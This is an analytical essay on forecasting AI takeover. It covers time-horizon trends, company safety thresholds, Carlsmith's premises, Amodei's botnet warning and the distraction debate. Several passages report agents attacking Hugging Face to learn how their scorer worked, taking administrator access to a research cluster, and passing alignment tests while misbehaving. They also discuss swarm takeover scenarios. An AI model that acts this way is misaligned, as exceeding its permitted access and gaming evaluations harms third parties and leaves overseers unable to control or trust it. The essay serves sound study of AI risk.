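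Growth in computing power could slow down. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple model in which longer time horizons come from more computing power and better algorithms, and finding those algorithms also takes computing power. In that model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Four-month doublings would become eight-month ones, and a time horizon of one working month would be 27 months away instead of 14. But the model assumes that AI can't speed up its own development through better software alone, which some researchers expect it to do.

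METR's findings at Anthropic are the best evidence that AI progress is speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index of test scores, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and it saw no significant bottleneck ahead. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Employees who used the strongest internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive. If that is even roughly true, something is preventing most of the productivity gain from speeding up model improvement.

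Small differences in how a forecast curve bends can move the predicted date by decades. In a January post, METR (2026) published a warning from a main author on the time-horizon paper about a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. A single setting, which controls how much easier or harder each new doubling is than the last, could move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there was little data for choosing it. The *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, treats a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030.

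### Why the trend may measure the wrong thing

If the trend holds, agents in 2027 will be able to complete tasks that take a person a working month, but this would be true of software tasks like METR's and not necessarily of other work. When METR applied its method to tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer, the time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and real-world ones. A computer scores every task, none involves other agents, few involve scarce resources, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will bring the disasters or the abundance that people think it predicts.

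His list matters especially for a takeover, because opponents would be trying to stop the agents, and a company that discovered one attempt might shut them all down. An agent that does a month of programming alone, with unlimited chances to fix its errors, hasn't shown that it can deceive a security team for a month.

Witkin goes too far, though, when he says we can learn almost nothing from the graph. A rogue agent would need to program and hack, and the agents in July cooperated and competed for scarce help even though METR's suite has no tasks of that kind. A rising horizon is decent evidence that one obstacle to a takeover is shrinking, but it doesn't measure the other obstacles and is no evidence about whether agents would want to try.

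Researchers can check whether the benchmark trend carries over to real work. Naam found that agents inside the AI companies reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear instructions. He estimates that the benchmark trend is 33 times OpenAI's figure. Part of this gap arises because researchers work faster on projects they already know. If the gap stays constant, performance on real work will follow the same curve about five doublings later. Naam thinks the gap is widening, in which case the curve is a poor guide to real work at any date.

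### Thresholds fixed in advance

After an event, people can easily interpret it as confirming what they already thought. One remedy is to write down beforehand what would count as dangerous and what to do about it. Several AI companies do this in safety frameworks, which list capabilities and the safeguards that a model with those capabilities must have.

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

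On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra met this standard. That was enough to trigger a response, which is sensible when there might be no proof until the damage is done. The company paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and began monitoring its reasoning wherever it ran with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that this finding and the Hugging Face attack led the company to pause part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold for longer.

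By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

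The framework allowed OpenAI to release a model rated "Critical" if its safeguards kept the risk of severe harm low, and OpenAI itself judged that they did. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to receive the rating. OpenAI at first reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

The threshold worked as an advance test should, because it led OpenAI to delay a valuable product under a standard the company had written earlier. But the wording left a lot to judgment. It is unclear whether a browser, an operating system and one browser component count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, and AISI's later network test, which Astra passed every time, suggests that this was right. A company in a worse financial position could have chosen the laxer reading.

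No model had yet received the Critical rating when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The rating measures capability, but the attack resulted largely from propensity and weak isolation. In August OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework, and that it would revise the document. That is a good reason for a revision, but a company that rewrites its thresholds as its models approach them can always stay below them. Outsiders can guard against this if the company keeps the old version public and states how each new model would have rated under it.

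When a threshold is hard to locate, people can disagree about whether it has been crossed, as with Anthropic's threshold for AI research. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this threshold as the point where the company's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached it. METR's best estimate for October was a twofold speed-up, but the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. Ajeya Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

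She may be right, depending on what one counts. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised it to about 1.7, which is below the threshold. If one counts the whole speed-up, Anthropic is roughly at the threshold. The measure is also an index of test scores, which may rise faster than abilities that are harder to test. The threshold was supposed to prevent this kind of argument. Anthropic could have avoided some of it by specifying in advance the index, the starting period and how it would treat uncertainty.

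Sarma and colleagues recommend similar triggers for governments. Two examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to drop plans that assume AGI is far away. The first is fairly easy to check, but someone would have to define "substantially" before anyone could use the second.

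### The evidence dilemma

Even a good threshold doesn't determine how much evidence people should demand before they act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

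The case for acting early is strongest where a mistake would be permanent. People made aircraft safer by studying crashes, but nobody could learn from an AI takeover that way. Protections also take time to build, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious may finish too late. AI companies also control much of the evidence. Anthropic, for example, cut material from METR's report. If outsiders need proof before they act, a company can delay action by withholding data.

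People who favor waiting point out that precautions have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Axios reports that Astra's safeguards can slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The limits on its hacking tools also keep them from many people who would use them to find and repair flaws. Early rules may also target the wrong thing, as a rule based only on capability ratings would have done in July. Companies and officials build their routines around a rule, and it can be hard to remove even after the evidence no longer supports it.

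People can often agree on a precaution without agreeing on the risk. The first of the two engineers put the risk of losing control at 25%, and the second put it at 12%. If a safeguard would halve the risk, the first should accept it at up to 12.5% of the cost of a loss of control, and the second at up to 6%. Both should therefore accept any safeguard that costs less than 6% of the loss, and they need to argue only about those that cost between 6% and 12.5%. The weak point is the assumption that the safeguard halves the risk. Opponents of a measure often doubt that it would work at all, and a different estimate of the risk doesn't answer that doubt.

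Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about military planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also suggest that the timing of a policy should depend on the kind of harm it addresses. Governments can adjust jobs policies as employment changes, because unemployment shows up in statistics and they can respond to it afterward. Security measures should be based on what models can do, before anyone has used those abilities to cause harm.

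I think the evidence required should depend on the action it is meant to justify, rather than on a single standard of proof. Isolating tests from the internet is cheap and easy to undo, so a serious possibility of harm is enough to justify it. A long halt to all advanced AI development would be expensive and would deny people useful medicines and tools, so it would need much stronger evidence or a much larger risk.

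Better evidence would ease the dilemma for both sides. Cotra told Mother Jones' readers, in effect, that the debate needs far more concrete evidence, and of higher quality, and her critics say the same. Shortages of researchers and access are bigger obstacles than money. According to Business Standard, METR had secured about $71 million in commitments but had only around 35 employees, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to find enough researchers. Anthropic has said it will let six METR staff work almost as employees do, but it grants that access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

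## Checking a forecast of AI takeover

A forecast of AI takeover combines several claims about what people will build, how it will behave and whether anyone can stop it. Evidence may support some of these claims and be irrelevant to others, so the first step is to separate them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to do this is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith (2021) wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering or military strategy. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

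He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The short labels come from a later paper by the philosopher David Thorstad.

| Premise | What it claims will be true by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to use | 40% |
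| Power-seeking | Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The chance that all six are true is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Out of 1,000 possible futures, such systems are feasible in 650. In 520 of those, people also have strong reasons to build them, and in 208 of the 520, alignment is hard too. Damage reaches a trillion dollars in about 135 of these 208 futures. People permanently lose power in 54 of the 135, and in 51 of those, the loss is a catastrophe.

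In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had never claimed much precision. When he used his lowest and highest plausible numbers for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The premises are more useful than the total, because two people who disagree about the total can compare their numbers for each premise and find where they differ.

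### Whether multiplying understates the risk

Carlsmith warned that the number of premises can distort the final probability. People rarely give any claim a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the combined probability. Someone who gives every premise 80% gets 51% with three premises and 26% with six. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

To check for it, Carlsmith also compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he chose the numbers to be consistent with the longer version. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the same premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which makes 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares attributes part of the gap to Carlsmith's method. But both men multiplied probabilities for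 the same three premises, so most of the gap must come from their beliefs about AI. Soares is almost certain that alignment is hard and that people won't recover from failure.

The objection is stronger when the premises share a cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI. In a careless world, a trillion-dollar disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and so does a failure to contain it. In a careful world, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over both worlds, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But a disaster would be a strong sign that the world is careless, which would raise the chance of failing to contain it to 82%. The correct chance of both is therefore 0.50 × 0.82, or 41%.

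Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so his method can in principle account for how one premise affects another, but it is hard to really imagine that the earlier premises have come true. For example, one reason he gave alignment difficulty only 40% was that 50 years is a long time to make progress. If the systems arrive in 2028, that reason mostly disappears, so early arrival should raise his probability for alignment difficulty as well as his probability that the systems arrive. Soares says he would be much more hopeful if AGI came after 2070.

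Carlsmith replies that some outcomes do need many things to go wrong, and that the difficulty of alignment has little to do with how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond. He also concedes that 5% is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

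Soares recommends also listing what would have to go right for people to survive and multiplying those probabilities. This has the opposite bias, underestimating the chance of survival, since people might survive without everything on the list. But comparing the two calculations can reveal an error. If they give a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of survival, at least one is wrong, because the two should add up to 100%.

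### What the evidence of 2026 adds

It looks far more likely than it did in 2021 that AI with all three of Carlsmith's properties can be built. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics and broken into a hardened network without help, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face made plans and took account of how their scorer worked. It is less clear that any system combines all three properties at a level that would give it power outside a computer.

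The evidence on incentives is also strong. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, told a US Senate subcommittee in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate AI research. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he cites estimates that each company uses around half its computing power for AI research and development.

If the first two premises are now certain, Carlsmith's probabilities for the last four multiply to about 10%, before any correction for AI arriving early. The remaining disagreement is about those four premises.

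Alignment difficulty is the hardest of these to assess. Kokotajlo says the July agents had apparently received some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests, so neither the training nor the tests were good enough. He expects tests to become less informative as models get better at recognizing them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats this ability to tell training from use as a precondition of the danger. On the other hand, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the decoys that its predecessor had gone after in more than half of the tests. But Carlsmith's premise compares how hard two kinds of system are to build, and nobody has measured that.

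This premise and the one about power-seeking both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that agents will therefore pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for takeover works only if agents want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He finds no argument that establishes this.

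Some of his evidence looks weaker now. He asked the older model GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumors to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But many of the July agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway, so a model's stated judgment is a poor guide to its conduct. His main point still holds. Those agents broke into other people's systems to get a better result on a test, which is power-seeking on a small scale, but nothing they did shows how far they would have gone for that result.

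No incident in 2026 came close to the trillion dollars of damage in the power-seeking premise, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gave this premise a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and people to respond, as some countries did when they cut back nuclear power after accidents. The smaller failures have now come, so it is worth watching how people respond. Soares expects such warnings to help less. He thinks few systems would be strong enough to do trillions of dollars of damage but too weak to take over, so on his view the absence of such a disaster is little reassurance.

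Human disempowerment remains a prediction. The closest evidence is METR's finding that in early 2026 agents lacked the means to keep a rogue deployment going against a company determined to stop it. Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely a question of values, which no incident could settle. Some philosophers deny that it would be, for instance because they think AI successors might be wiser than people, and Carlsmith says he hasn't thought about the question very much.

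Rejecting one of his premises doesn't show that AI is safe, either. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) includes two other routes to disaster that don't require a power-seeking AI: people using AI to cause a catastrophe, and a few people using it to seize control of a democracy.

### Amodei's botnet forecast

Most forecasts are less explicit than Carlsmith's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in his September 12, 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely.

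The essay excerpts in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO issues biggest AI warning yet* show that he meant a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, with a similar level of misalignment but greater capabilities. The forecast window runs from March 12 to September 12, 2027, so December 2026 was too early to score it.

"Could be capable" is much weaker than "will". A swarm might have the ability but no tendency to use it, or its developer might keep it contained. Amodei's sentence also gives no probability, and "could" is compatible with anything from 5% to 60%. Press coverage lost some of this uncertainty. In the web title of its article, Tom's Guide wrote that "we're 6–12 months away from AI swarming the internet". VentureBeat's report, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026), keeps "could" but shortens the window to half a year in its opening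 sentence.

Even if this forecast came true, AI would not have taken over human affairs. Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, though he added that it could grow as AI improved. That estimate is below Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold for power-seeking and much further below disempowerment.

Security specialists disagreed about the forecast. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify says that taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Dhamani also asks what "take over" would mean in practice. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, says swarms could already do billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. These views are compatible, because an attacker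 can do enormous harm without controlling most of the internet.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to cost as a limit on a swarm. An ordinary botnet runs on its victims' machines almost for free, but a swarm needs models and a lot of computing power. If it uses a commercial model, the provider can cut it off, and if it uses an open one, somebody has to pay for the computers. That might be affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's simulated company cost $168, so a million such runs would cost $168 million, though each run began with a foothold already in place. A swarm could also steal computing power. The agents in July gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters before anyone there noticed, so the need for computing power limits a swarm only if somebody is watching for theft.

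A checkable version of the capability claim might read as follows. By September 12, 2027, agents built on one company's models and working without human help will start from a single machine in an isolated network of 10,000 varied devices. They will take control of more than half the devices within a week, and a professional security team will fail to remove them within a month. The numbers are arbitrary, and such a network is far smaller than the internet, but anyone can set the terms in advance. The agents would have to be able to pass this test for Amodei's claim to be true, but passing it wouldn't be enough to prove the claim.

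| What happens by September 12, 2027 | "A swarm could do it" | "A swarm will do it" |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pass this test | Supported, but not shown for the whole internet | Slightly more likely |
| Agents with a good harness and a large budget fail it | Less likely | Less likely |
| Agents seize most of the real internet on their own and hold it | True | True |
| Criminals direct agents to build a very large botnet | Somewhat more likely | Not shown, because people chose the targets |
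| Nobody runs a test, and no such botnet appears | Hardly affected | False for this window |

The last row matters most because it is the easiest to misread. If September 2027 passes without a swarm taking over the internet, critics will be right that it didn't happen, but they will have learned little about whether it could have. Defenders of the forecast shouldn't use the word "could" to avoid ever being wrong, and running the test is the best way to prevent that.

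The evidence available in December 2026 favors a weaker version of the claim. AISI's results show that agents can move through one hardened network when nobody is defending it. A swarm could plausibly compromise a very large number of poorly protected machines by September 2027. Nothing published so far supports extending this to "the entire internet", and Sabin notes that Amodei gave few details of how that would happen.

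A forecast can justify preparation even if it is unlikely to come true. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* distinguishes anticipation from prediction, giving the example of people who insure their houses against floods without expecting a flood.

### Probabilities of different things

Amodei's sentence had no number, but other forecasters have given numbers. People often compare these numbers as if they were competing answers to one question.

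| Who | Event | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI does the whole AI research process | About 50% by the end of 2028 | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | More than 10% within ten years | None |
| Carlsmith, as revised in 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | More than 10% by 2070 | None |
| Christiano and Wiblin | AI takeover | About 50% | People build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
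| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly nonphysical occupation | Median of 2050 | It happens this century |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047 | The same |

Kokotajlo's 50% and Hubinger's 10% don't conflict, because automated AI research could come in 2028 and go well, or not lead to superintelligence for many years. Someone who accepted exactly these two figures could still put the chance of extinction by 2036, given that research is automated by 2028, anywhere from zero to 20%. It would be 20% if extinction happens only in futures where research is automated by then, because 10% is a fifth of 50%.

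Small changes in wording can also change a forecast. Tom's Hardware paraphrased Hubinger as giving a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade, although the post it quoted said more than 10% "within the next decade". The paraphrase turned a minimum into a point estimate and cut the period from ten years to about four.

The institute's dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records, most of whom qualified through a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ended in 2014, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Their median date of 2047 assumes that the milestone arrives this century, and their median probability for that was 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so they gave the milestone a chance of only about 40% by 2047. (This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different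 people.)

That milestone is also much broader than Kokotajlo's. A company could automate its own research before any AI could outdo a top judge or therapist. But there is still a real disagreement, because Kokotajlo thinks automated research would quickly lead to AI that is better than the best humans at everything. If he is right, a gap of nearly 20 years between the two milestones is far too long.

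The choice of milestone can matter more than the choice of expert. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The same people's median date for the full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later. Rewording the same question could move the date by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 date matches the superforecasters' only by coincidence, since the two groups were answering different questions.

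People who repeat a forecast can easily drop its conditions, just as they can drop its definitions. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years, but only if exponential progress continued, which he called "not certain".

### Track records

One way to choose between forecasters is to check their past forecasts. AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it describes events period by period. It predicted that agents would be clumsy and unreliable in mid-2025, that by early 2026 AI assistants would make the leading company's algorithms improve 50% faster, and that by March 2027 the company would have an AI that was better than its best programmers.

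The AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in early 2026. It found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At that pace, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman programmer become about 35, which moves the date to March 2028. The scenario's own writers did the grading, so an outside check would be useful. For 2026, the nearest comparison is METR's estimate that AI had raised the pace of model improvement at Anthropic by about 70% by October. The scenario predicted a smaller gain at an earlier date, and it used a different measure.

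*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026* shows that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. Everyone in the comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but it means a critic should score the forecast published on a given date, not whichever version turned out best.

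Skeptical forecasts have failed too, including Landgrebe and Smith's about Turing's test, AISI's about its hardest network, and one about scientific discovery that Narayanan and Kapoor made with three people behind AI 2027. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median answers from experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 3.5 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, reaches about four hours by Naam's reading of METR's chart.

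Forecasts that overestimated AI are just as easy to find, such as Hinton's about radiologists. Anyone can make a camp look foolish by choosing its worst predictions, so a fair comparison has to count all of each camp's predictions, including the dull ones that came true.

The Brier score is a standard way to measure the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

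Suppose three people forecast the same four events, of which three happen.

| Forecaster | Probability given to each event | Squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Ben | 50% | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Carla | 100% | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |

Ana scores best. Carla was right three times out of four but scores no better than Ben, who knew nothing, because the scoring rule heavily penalizes forecasts that are certain but wrong.

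The same arithmetic shows that a single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Kokotajlo's 50% for the end of 2028 will score 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasts of extinction can be scored only if humanity survives. If it survives the next ten years, someone who gave extinction a 10% chance will score 0.01 and someone who gave it 1% will score 0.0001, a smaller difference than one ordinary question could make. Forecasters of takeover therefore have to earn trust on questions that resolve sooner, such as time horizons, the automation of research and the number of serious incidents. Sarma and colleagues found too few resolved forecasts about AGI to judge how well calibrated anyone is. The superforecasters' record comes mainly from geopolitical questions over a few years, so it is only modest evidence about 2047.

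### The argument from incentives

Because forecasters have so few scores, people often judge them by their motives. Critics have dismissed AI companies' warnings as hype to excite investors and customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down*. Others suspect the companies of seeking favorable rules.

The suspicion has some basis. A company that warns its product may soon be able to seize the internet is also claiming that the product is very powerful. In his essay, Amodei asked the US government to consider antitrust waivers so that AI companies could set safety standards together, and established companies could use such an arrangement against newcomers. He also wants democracies to keep as large a lead in AI over autocracies as possible, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.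 His own company would be among those holding that lead.

People who resign are harder to explain this way, because they give up a salary and have less to gain from the company's hype. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives express more of it in private. Joe Benton left an Anthropic safety team and wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition". Kokotajlo left OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. Such people may still gain attention or a new career in AI safety. Resignations are also not a fair sample of opinion inside the companies, because employees who find the warnings silly have no reason to resign over them. Carlsmith similarly admits that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

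Delays are better evidence than words that AI companies believe their own warnings, because delays cost money. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, which a company would be less likely to offer if it had invented the danger. Senior staff at both companies signed the open letter on pacing AI, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Agreement between rivals makes it less likely that the warnings are one firm's sales pitch, though rivals campaigning together for favorable rules could issue the same warnings.

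Likelihood ratios show how much a company's motive should affect the weight given to its warning. Suppose a company would issue a warning with 80% probability if the danger were real and 60% if it weren't. The ratio is only 1.33, so the warning raises a 10% probability of danger to about 13%. If the company would delay a valuable product with 40% probability if the danger were real and 10% if it weren't, the ratio is 4, and a delay raises the same 10% to about 31%. These numbers are invented, and a short pause after a break-in may show only that the company needed to repair its security. But a warning that serves the company's interests has a ratio close to 1, so it should hardly change anyone's mind in either direction.

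A motive can be a reason to distrust someone without making their claims false. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. A reader can check the company's claims against fire statistics, which don't depend on its sincerity. For AI, METR's staff inspected the July records and AISI ran its own tests, and a reader can weigh those findings while ignoring everything Amodei says. Skeptics have interests too. Most of the specialists who commented on the botnet forecast, on both sides, work for companies that sell security products.

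Past calls for restraint give some reason to wait for action before believing new ones. Elon Musk signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but no pause followed. Kokotajlo told the senators that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed pacing but hadn't yet meaningfully done it. He proposed a test that doesn't require guessing at motives. If the companies really slow down, measured progress toward automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI will fall below its earlier trend.

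## Whether concern about the future crowds out present harms

Some critics of takeover forecasts object mainly to the attention the forecasts get. They say AI is already hurting people, so the public should spend less time on a catastrophe that may never come.

### The distraction argument

An early version of this argument appeared in May 2023, when *No need to wait for the future* (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2023) urged people to focus on today's problems rather than science fiction. A month later, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gave two reasons for doing so. The first was that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete and investors to spend, which helps technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The second was that such talk lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

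In 2026 several writers revived the argument that concern about future AI distracts from present harms. In February, Griffin's *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?*, published in The Independent, responded to a safety researcher who had left Anthropic warning that the world was in peril. Griffin points to murders and suicides in which chatbots may have played a part, and fears that "grand statements" about the future will obscure such threats. In September, Branko Marcetic argued in Jacobin that a fixation on superintelligence makes people forget the damage that error-ridden AI does now. In October, an article in The Nation argued that speculation about AI escaping control "helps us avoid thinking" about AI that obeys, such as the targeting software the Israeli army used in Gaza.

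In Marcetic's most striking example, which comes from CNN, an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons program. Military planes had already taken off for an operation to board the ship when officials looked into the report and called off the operation. The danger came from people trusting the chatbot, and didn't require it to be clever or to disobey anyone.

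The distraction argument can contain three claims: that present harms are real, that future threats are unlikely, and that attention to one takes attention away from the other. Not everyone who makes the argument accepts all three. Marcetic says people should still worry about rogue agents and superintelligence. The Nation concedes that nobody can completely dismiss the researchers' fears, and calls for governments to nationalize AI companies. Neither article's argument depends on future threats being unlikely.

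That claim doesn't follow from the existence of present harms. Polluted tap water in a town doesn't show that the dam above the town is sound. If the same company maintains both, the pollution may even be a bad sign about the dam.

Models can be unreliable at one task and extremely capable at another, so the harms Marcetic attributes to AI's errors don't show that the technology is too poor to threaten anyone's control. In the same year as the ship incident, two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardened network in every completed run.

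Richard Seymour argues separately that the future threat is unfounded, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He says that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that researchers who say it has a "goal" are describing a regular pattern in its output. In his view, takeover theorists then treat this description as a real cause that can generate further goals, such as self-preservation.

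Seymour is right that talk of goals can mislead, but a pattern of behavior can do damage whatever produces it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told to solve test problems, and they also set out to learn how the scorer worked because that would help their results. To show that a takeover is unlikely, Seymour would need to explain why such patterns can't extend to gaining and keeping power, and whether a model has an inner life doesn't settle that question.

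In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026), a reply to skeptics on the left, Leigh Phillips lists earlier scares that came to nothing, from overpopulation to microscopic black holes. Phillips points out, though, that the wolves were real in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. A false alarm is a good reason to put less trust in the person who raised it, but it is poor evidence about a different danger.

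### An experiment on readers

The claim that concern about future AI takes attention from present harms is causal, so researchers can test it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 from the United States.

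One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups only in subject. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

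The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| The same | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
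| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| The same | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| The same | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

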